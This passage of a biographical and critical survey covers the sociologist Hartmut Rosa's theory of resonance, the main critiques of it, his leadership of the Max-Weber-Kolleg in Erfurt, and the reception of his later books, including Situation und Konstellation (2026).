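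The metaphor comes from acoustics, where one tuning fork sets another vibrating. Neuhann and Kaczynski cite the philosopher Dieter Thomä's objection that this works because the two forks have the same pitch. Rosa, however, says that resonance requires another voice that remains different and may contradict, because where everyone agrees, each person hears only an echo. For this reason he gave up his first idea that resonance and alienation simply exclude each other. Teenagers, for example, become strangers to their parents, their teachers and even their own bodies, and without this period of alienation they would not find a voice with which to answer anyone.

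Rosa's account is less clear about what answers when a person resonates with a thing. The sociologist Tsuo-Yu Cheng asked how a mountain can resonate with a hiker although it neither listens nor replies. A robot cat does both, yet Rosa holds that it can hardly resonate with its owner. Rosa replied in 2023 that the mountain seems to have something like a will of its own and strikes the hiker as valuable in itself, whereas the robot's owner only works out which input triggers which reaction. He conceded that this distinction may rest on an idea of life that he could not yet spell out.

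In the 2026 interview, Rosa lists the elements a little differently. After affection, self-efficacy and transformation, he names "a moment of transgression", meaning a step beyond what one expected, and he treats uncontrollability as a feature of the whole process. When he speaks of politics, he adds a fifth element, a space whose conditions make resonance possible. This matters because politicians can change those conditions.

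### Brumlik and the charge of reconciliation

Micha Brumlik, a German scholar of education and philosophy, reacted to the book in 2016 by announcing the "end of critical theory". According to Neuhann and Kaczynski, he argued that Rosa looks at society with a romantic wish for reconciliation and so gives up the harshness and clear-sightedness of earlier critical theorists, who refused to accept existing conditions.

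Rosa had given him some cause, since he himself calls resonance a romantic concept and opposes it to rationalism. He answered his critics in *Resonanzen und Dissonanzen* (Peters and Schulz 2017), a volume of essays on his work, under the title "Für eine affirmative Revolution" ("For an Affirmative Revolution"). Erulo, in *Resonanz und Emanzipation*, sees this as a break with Adorno's negative method by someone who claims descent from Adorno's generation. In the interview with Schiermer, Rosa defends himself by saying that rejecting everything is easy. He argues that the first generation feared above all that people would stop believing in a different kind of life, and that Adorno's "mimesis", Walter Benjamin's "aura" and Marcuse's "eros" were placeholders for it. Rosa wanted to describe what they had only hinted at.

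Brumlik's verdict also fits poorly with what Rosa says about modern society. Honneth thinks modern societies can be cured of their pathologies, but Rosa considers these pathologies part of the basic structure of such societies, so Rosa is the less reconciled of the two. Schmieder (2016), in *Mehr Dissonanz wagen!*, even credits Rosa's critique of acceleration with bringing critical theory back to its core project after a detour through theories of communication.

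Neuhann and Kaczynski raise a more difficult problem. Resonance is momentary and nobody can produce it, yet Rosa uses it to judge institutions that last for decades. He also says that a good society must leave room for alienation, but he does not say how much. Pollack (2023) similarly objected in *Wenn es nicht schwingt und singt …* that acceleration and resonance belong to different levels of argument, so resonance can hardly be the solution to acceleration.

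Rosa answers that critics should judge the conditions for resonance, not the experience itself. In the 2026 interview he names time pressure, competition and fear as the main obstacles to resonance. A man hurrying to catch a plane has to ignore even someone he might have fallen in love with, and in an accelerated society, Rosa says, people are always on their way to the airport. Focusing on conditions makes the theory usable as criticism, since one can ask whether a hospital gives its nurses time to listen. The theory is more useful for showing that conditions are bad than for choosing between two tolerable ones.

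### Vandenberghe's criticism and Rosa's replies

Vandenberghe published the most thorough critique in a special issue of the *Journal of Chinese Sociology* that Rosa edited with Cheng. He originally wrote mainly a reconstruction of Rosa's thought, and developed the criticism because two anonymous reviewers insisted on it. He divides Rosa's career into four phases: social philosophy (1994–2001), the theory of acceleration (2001–2009), the critique of alienation (2009–2011) and the theory of resonance since then. In the first phase, Rosa explains Taylor's thought. In the second, he turns Taylor's complaint about the "runaway machine" of economic growth into sociology, and in the third he follows Taylor in judging a society by its own values. In the fourth, Taylor's contrast between naturalism and expressivism returns as the contrast between alienation and resonance.

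Vandenberghe also blames the theory's faults on Taylor's romanticism. He argues that Rosa took over its nostalgia for community and distrust of autonomy, and gave up the appeal to reason. His example is the followers of Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, who rode behind him on motorcycles in their thousands. They were moved, felt powerful and believed in something higher. Rosa would call this an echo chamber, but Vandenberghe thinks Rosa can do so only because he already disapproves of it. In his view, resonance shows what people find meaningful, but it takes reason to judge whether it is right.

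In 2020 Rosa answered five papers in the *Journal of Political Power* under the title "Beethoven, the Sailor, the Boy and the Nazi". One was by Keohane (2020), who had written about Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. The Nazi in the title refers to the objection that people at a fascist rally seem to resonate too. Rosa returned to this objection in a 2023 reply, where he says that such a rally meets only one of his four criteria for resonance. The crowd is deeply affected, but it shuts out every difference, protects a fixed identity and lets individual voices merge with the leader's. An observer can check this without relying on political preferences, just as a video might show that a man who remembers a wonderful conversation never listened.

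This answers the charge of circularity for crowds that chant in unison. It is less convincing for a movement whose members argue among themselves, change one another's minds and finally agree to drive out their neighbours. Rosa would reply that the members have refused to hear their neighbours, and that oppression always takes away people's voice and with it their chance of resonance. But then the theory needs a principle that everyone has a claim to be heard, which looks much like the principle that Vandenberghe, following Habermas, wants to ground in reason.

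Rosa also denies that he is an anti-modernist, a conservative or a nostalgic, though he softens the denial with "or at least: not really". He would give up the process of modernization, by which he means dynamic stabilization, but he wants to keep and extend the project of modernity, the aim of letting people govern their own lives. He does not believe that people in the past enjoyed more resonance. He wants to conserve living things and their voices, not institutions or traditional values. He concludes that a society which shuts out immigrants, forbids same-sex love or criminalises abortion silences people in the way his theory condemns. These positions are hardly reactionary, but a sceptic could ask whether he derived them from his theory of resonance or already held them.

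Rosa complains that Vandenberghe reads all his work through the first book, on Taylor, and overlooks how far Rosa has moved since. Rosa's statements of 2026 support both men. He says that alienation has been central to his work since the dissertation, and he did already complain there of "non-places" and "non-things" to which nobody can feel attached. But he also says that he has largely given up the concept of identity, on which that book rested. In *Alienation and Acceleration* and *Resonanz*, he still asked how people relate to the world, but he gave a different answer.

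Other critical theorists continue the argument in *Resonanz und Kritik*, a collection published by Suhrkamp. In it, Rainer Forst, a Frankfurt philosopher in the tradition of Habermas, defends the rational critique of social unreason, and Honneth asks whether resonance is the foundation of human relations to the world or only one possible form of them.

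## Directing the Max-Weber-Kolleg in Erfurt, 2013–2026

In October 2013 Rosa became director of the Max-Weber-Kolleg while keeping his chair at Jena, about 40 kilometres away. The Kolleg, which the University of Erfurt has run since 1998, is named after Max Weber, who was born in the city. Scholars of sociology, history, philosophy, theology, religious studies, law and economics come as fellows for a limited time to pursue their own research, as at other institutes for advanced study. The Kolleg is also a graduate school that awards its own doctorates, so the fellows also supervise doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

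Rosa took over a strong institution with an uncertain future. In 2008 the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises the federal and state governments, had rated the Kolleg one of nine excellent institutes among more than 250 doing sociological research. But in 2010 a public dispute began over how independent of the university it should remain. The sociologist Hans Joas left for Freiburg in 2011, and the ancient historian Wolfgang Spickermann led the Kolleg as interim dean until Rosa arrived.

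Fellows bring their own projects, so a director shapes the research mainly by finding questions that several fellows can share and money to pursue them. Rosa brought the question of how people relate to the world, which he was then working on for *Resonanz*.

### Relations to the world, ancient and modern

The question suited an institute with many historians of religion. Rosa's deputy, Jörg Rüpke, was already studying "lived ancient religion", meaning what individuals did and experienced, whereas earlier scholars had studied cults and the official religion of the city. In 2016 an application for a new research building succeeded, with Rosa as spokesman. The research planned for it compares cultures by what attracts people, repels them or leaves them indifferent.

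The clearest case is a graduate school on "resonant self-world relations" in ancient and modern religious practices, which Erfurt ran with the University of Graz from 2017 to 2025. The German Research Foundation and its Austrian counterpart funded it. According to his German CV from the University of Erfurt, Rosa was a co-applicant and the deputy spokesman. He had introduced classicists to resonance in 2016, in a volume on ancient religious practices that Spickermann co-edited in Graz.

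A Roman trader who fell ill might promise Mercury an altar in return for his recovery, and put it up once he was well. In Rosa's terms, he addressed something beyond his control and took his recovery as an answer. The altar also tied him to a place and to the neighbours who read his name on it. A doctoral researcher could compare this with a modern pilgrimage and ask whether the two practices connect people to the world in the same way.

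Such a comparison could test Vandenberghe's suspicion that resonance is only a Romantic ideal. If people long before Romanticism arranged their rituals around the hope of an answer, the concept applies beyond its German sources. But the evidence is hard to interpret. Many Roman altars end with the same formula, which records that the donor fulfilled the vow willingly and deservedly. It shows that he kept a bargain but not whether the experience changed him, and change is part of Rosa's definition of resonance.

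### Paris and Bruno Latour

In 2016 Rosa was also a visiting professor in Paris, at the Fondation Maison des sciences de l'homme and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales. He already had readers in France, as *Beschleunigung* had come out in French in 2010, three years before the English translation. He later published some books in France first. *Remède à l'accélération* (2018) collects impressions of a journey to China and texts on resonance, and a volume of conversations with Nathanaël Wallenhorst appeared in French in 2022 and in German in 2024.

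French readers also used his ideas politically. In 2020 the Convivialists, a circle of intellectuals who seek ways to live together without endless growth, published a book on learning to change the world with Rosa. The following year he was patron of the Nuit des Idées, an evening of public debates that the Institut français held simultaneously in 42 countries.

Rosa's most important French interlocutor was Bruno Latour, the sociologist and philosopher of science, with whom he held a public dialogue in 2020. Latour had long argued that sociologists should count things such as microbes, machines and rivers among the participants in social life. Rosa published two essays in 2016 and a chapter in 2021 that treat Latour's work as "another" sociology of the relation to the world. Latour's view appeals to Rosa because he too needs things to be more than passive objects for people to use. But Latour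 distrusted critics who claim to see through everyone else's illusions, while Rosa wants to keep critical theory. The 2021 chapter appeared in a volume Rosa co-edited on critical theory and the "new materialisms", a family of theories that give matter an active role.

### Uncontrollability

Rosa expanded on *Resonanz* in a short book about the uncontrollability of resonance, *Unverfügbarkeit* (2018), published in English as *Uncontrollability* (2020). His opening example is snow. A child who wakes to the first snow of the year did not make it fall and cannot keep it, because it melts in the hand. A snow cannon can cover a ski slope on schedule, but its snow doesn't cause the same excitement.

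Rosa argues that modern people try to control the world by making things visible, reachable, manageable and useful. A satellite image makes a mountain lake visible, a road makes it reachable, a dam regulates its water, and a power company sells the electricity. Each step may be sensible. But people who approach everything this way, including their own bodies and children, come to see the world as a series of "points of aggression", things still to be known, conquered or exploited. Rosa contends that a world completely under control could no longer move anyone.

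Rosa thinks resonance needs things that are partly within reach, since somebody who has never heard of the lake, or cannot get near it, will not be moved by it. He also thinks that the drive for control produces new and frightening kinds of uncontrollability, such as reactor meltdowns and climate change. In 2020 he and his Erfurt colleague Bettina Hollstein interpreted the coronavirus pandemic as an experience of this kind. The pandemic also gave him hope, because governments had stopped much of economic life within weeks. Borrowing Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the human capacity to begin something new, he argued that society could take a different path. Most of what stopped has since started again, which supports his theory of dynamic stabilization more than his hope.

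The argument is most convincing where control defeats its own purpose. Falling asleep is a familiar case, and Rosa thinks teaching is another. In a 2021 preface he writes that a pupil is not a coffee machine, because a teacher cannot make a poem matter to anyone by pressing the right button. The argument is weaker for people who have too little control. A tenant facing eviction already lives with plenty of uncontrollability. Vaccines are also a form of mastery, and few people would give them up for the sake of resonance. Rosa would agree in both cases, but he has no general test for when control has gone far enough.

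### Does democracy need religion?

*Demokratie braucht Religion* ("Democracy Needs Religion", 2022) grew out of a lecture to a Catholic audience in Würzburg. The 80-page book has a preface by Gregor Gysi, a Left Party politician who is not a believer. Rosa argues that citizens must listen as well as speak, and be ready to let other people's arguments change them. He thinks a society in a permanent hurry trains them to treat opponents as obstacles instead. His remedy is the "listening heart" that King Solomon asks God for in the Bible. He says churches have prayers, songs, festivals and quiet buildings in which people practise being addressed by something they do not control.

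Pollack, a sociologist of religion, starts his review by saying that a good sociological theory should be as simple as possible and as complex as necessary, with few but sharp distinctions. By that standard Rosa's title is a problem, because being useful to democracy is different from being indispensable to it. A choir or a trade union branch can also teach people to listen, and churches have often taught obedience. Rosa makes a good case that religion can help democracy, but not that democracy would fail without it. In 2025 the University of Bamberg Press published a 311-page volume of debates with Rosa that turned his title into a question.

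The sociologist David Inglis criticized Rosa more sharply in a 2026 review of *Time and World*, an English collection of Rosa's essays. He finds in it a Christian vision that fits poorly with critical theory, and suspects that Rosa's ideas comfort middle-class readers in search of themselves. The ideas' popularity alone is weak evidence for this suspicion, since a theory of exhaustion may be popular because many people are exhausted. The suspicion is harder to dismiss when the remedy is a more receptive attitude, because well-off readers can adopt one without giving anything up.

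### Property and other large projects

Since 2021 Rosa has been the spokesman of a collaborative research centre on the "structural change of property", which the universities of Jena and Erfurt run jointly with funding from the German Research Foundation. Its researchers study what is happening to private property, the basis of modern economies and much of modern law, and what might replace it.

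In a 2023 chapter, Rosa calls property the modern form of relation to the world. Owners may use a thing, exclude others from it, sell it or destroy it, so ownership is the legal version of the control he describes in *Unverfügbarkeit*. The relation changes when people pay for access instead. Someone who streams music can reach far more of it than a record collector could, but owns none of it and may lose a favourite album when a licence expires. In 2024 Rosa published *Nach dem Privateigentum?* ("After Private Property?") with the Jena sociologists Silke van Dyk and Tilman Reitz. The book covers goods and infrastructures as well as relations to the world. Because property rules determine who controls what, the subject brings Rosa back to his old dispute with Dörre over whether alienation or distribution comes first.

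According to his 2025 University of Erfurt CV, Rosa is also a principal investigator in Imaginamics, a cluster of excellence at Jena. Clusters of excellence are large research networks that universities win in a national competition. This one studies the practices and dynamics of "social imagining", or how people form shared pictures of their society and how these pictures change.

Rosa's most important honour is the 2023 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize. The German Research Foundation awards it for outstanding research in any field, and winners receive up to 2.5 million euros to spend on further work largely as they choose. The foundation had already financed several of Rosa's large projects, and he had sat on its review board for the social sciences from 2008 to 2016. Although he has benefited greatly from competitive funding, Rosa criticises competition, including in his own profession.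 In 2008 he described university rankings as a symptom of "hurry sickness".

### A public voice

Rosa writes for newspapers and magazines as well as academic journals. He had a column in the German *Philosophie Magazin*, has contributed for years to the weekly *Die Zeit*, and in 2015 discussed the good life with Joachim Gauck, then Germany's president, at a Protestant church congress. He has also written a short sociology of heavy metal and an essay on skateboarding as a form of resonance. Much of this popular work applies the idea of resonance to different subjects, which makes it easy to follow but gives critics the impression that he uses resonance to explain everything.

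His most contested public statements concern the war in Ukraine. In *Der Spiegel* in May 2022, he wrote that Germans would inevitably incur guilt in the debate over arms deliveries. In July he called for a halt and attacked "bellicists" who sit in safe living rooms. In 2025 he, the novelist Juli Zeh and others asked in *Die Zeit* for a more open debate about war and peace.

In *Spätmoderne in der Krise* (2021; in English *Late Modernity in Crisis*), a debate with the Berlin sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, Rosa defended the kind of theory behind such interventions. Reckwitz wants theorists to provide tools that expose contradictions and leave the conclusions open. Rosa wants what Taylor calls a "best account", the most convincing interpretation of the present as a whole, and he wants it to include a judgement of what is wrong and some idea of a remedy.

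### Situation and constellation

Rosa (2026) begins his latest diagnosis, *Situation und Konstellation*, by imagining an eleven-year-old girl who has saved her pocket money for a hamburger and drops it as she unwraps it. The man at the counter would like to give her another, which would be the high point of his day, but the rules forbid it, and he can only tell her to e-mail customer service.

The second example comes from football. In May 2023 Nils Petersen, a striker whom SC Freiburg supporters adored, came on in his last home match and scored. Near the end he headed a second goal into the top corner. The match was already decided and nobody protested. Then the video referee in Cologne found slight contact between two players in midfield, long before the goal, and the referee on the pitch had to disallow it. Rosa thinks the referee on the pitch, left to decide alone, might have taken the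 occasion into account, perhaps without noticing. The video referee is allowed to consider only whether there was contact. Rosa adds that many fans hate the system because they shout to influence the referee, and nobody in Cologne can hear them.

Rosa takes his two main terms, situation and constellation, from the philosopher Hermann Schmitz. A situation is a whole with blurred edges, and the people in it help to define what it is. A constellation consists of separate items in fixed, measurable and often yes-or-no relations, like the points that make up a star sign. (Adorno used the word in almost the opposite sense, for concepts that illuminate one another without a fixed definition.) People act in a situation, where they have some latitude and must use judgement based on experience. Faced with a constellation, they only execute a decision that another person or an algorithm has already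 made. Rosa argues that late-modern societies are turning people from actors into executors, and that people are doing this to themselves.

University teaching shows this change. Rosa used to decide himself whether a student could hand in an essay late. He might allow it because he knew she was diligent or thought her new topic was worth the delay. Now the electronic system closes on a fixed date, and she must apply to an examinations office where nobody has met her. Marking is changing in a similar way, with lists of criteria such as a clear question, a plausible structure and sufficient literature. Rosa has given top marks to essays that failed most of these criteria when the student was gripped by the subject and close to a discovery. He has also given a middling "satisfactory" to essays that met all of them.

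The motive for all this is often justice. Rosa grants that a professor with latitude can be arbitrary or corrupt, that a checklist shows students where they went wrong, and that there are overwhelmingly good reasons for fixed rules in public life. But he thinks the losses add up. At a conference in Aarhus in 2024, researchers described Danish service centres where homeless people could not get help they were entitled to because the computer required an address or a number they did not have. The staff treated these people harshly, which surprised the researchers. Rosa thinks the staff were passing on their own humiliation at being unable to help. He suspects that such powerlessness drains people's energy, contributes to burnout and makes slogans such as "Take Back Control" appealing.

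Rosa says that robots and artificial intelligence can carry out fixed procedures better, faster and more reliably than people. An AI could mark essays by checklist, set and grade multiple-choice tests, and probably do the work of the Danish clerks more efficiently, without having to face the people it turned away. He objects less to the machines than to the way institutions have already reduced human work to something a machine can do. He does not consider at length whether an AI might itself weigh a whole situation, which would blur his distinction.

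The book entered the *Spiegel* bestseller list at number four. According to Suhrkamp's *Situation and Constellation* page, it has sold more than 20,000 copies, and publishers have bought the rights for fifteen languages. In reviews quoted there, Jens-Christian Rabe of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* praises the anecdotes for their sense of the times, and Kilian Thomas of *Philosophie Magazin* reads the book as a plea for a mature liberalism.

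Academic reviewers recognised in the book Weber's older warning that bureaucracy would enclose modern people in a hard casing, known to English readers as the iron cage. Chimenti titled his review *A new kind of Iron Cage*. The reviewer for the European Journal of Social Theory was much harsher in June 2026 and suggested that the book marks the symbolic end of critical theory.

This reviewer objects that Rosa assumes the right judgement is obvious. Wolfsburg's supporters might have seen Petersen's goal differently, and if a farewell counts, the opposing goalkeeper's birthday might count too. Someone could also tell the girl to take better care of her food. The objection is strong because Rosa mostly picks cases in which his readers will share his sympathies. It is hard to defend judgement without discussing cases in which two experienced people disagree.

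The reviewer also points out that Rosa undercuts his own argument in the last chapter. Its title comes from *jeitinho* and *jugaad*, Brazilian and Indian words for improvised ways around an obstacle, and in it Rosa says that people everywhere constantly do what the rules forbid, since social life would otherwise stop. If so, the loss of latitude may be smaller than he claims. His own examples suggest a partial answer, which is that software may be closing gaps that paper rules left open. The man at the counter can slip the girl a burger when his boss is not looking, but the Danish clerk cannot get past a field that requires a number. It would take field research to show how often this happens.

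The most serious objection is that a strongman could use Rosa's concepts to claim that rules made by others are stifling life and that he alone has the judgement to set them aside. The reviewer finds nothing in the concepts to prevent this use, which resembles how the jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception. Rosa sees the danger and says that his talk of sovereign action may sound shocking. He also wants to regain latitude without abandoning the project of modernity. His example of the student who asks for more time contains a safeguard he could make more of. She has to explain her circumstances and the teacher has to give her reasons for the answer, whereas a leader who rules by exception does not have to give anyone reasons. The objection still stands because Rosa has not developed this into a rule for when discretion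 should give way to law.

Rosa has returned to the book's theme of dwindling energy. The University of Erfurt announces *Resonanz und soziale Energie* ("Resonance and Social Energy"), a book from Reclam on key concepts of critical theory, in a *Neue Publikation* notice. The university describes him there as director of the Max-Weber-Kolleg, and in 2026 he still held his chair at Jena.
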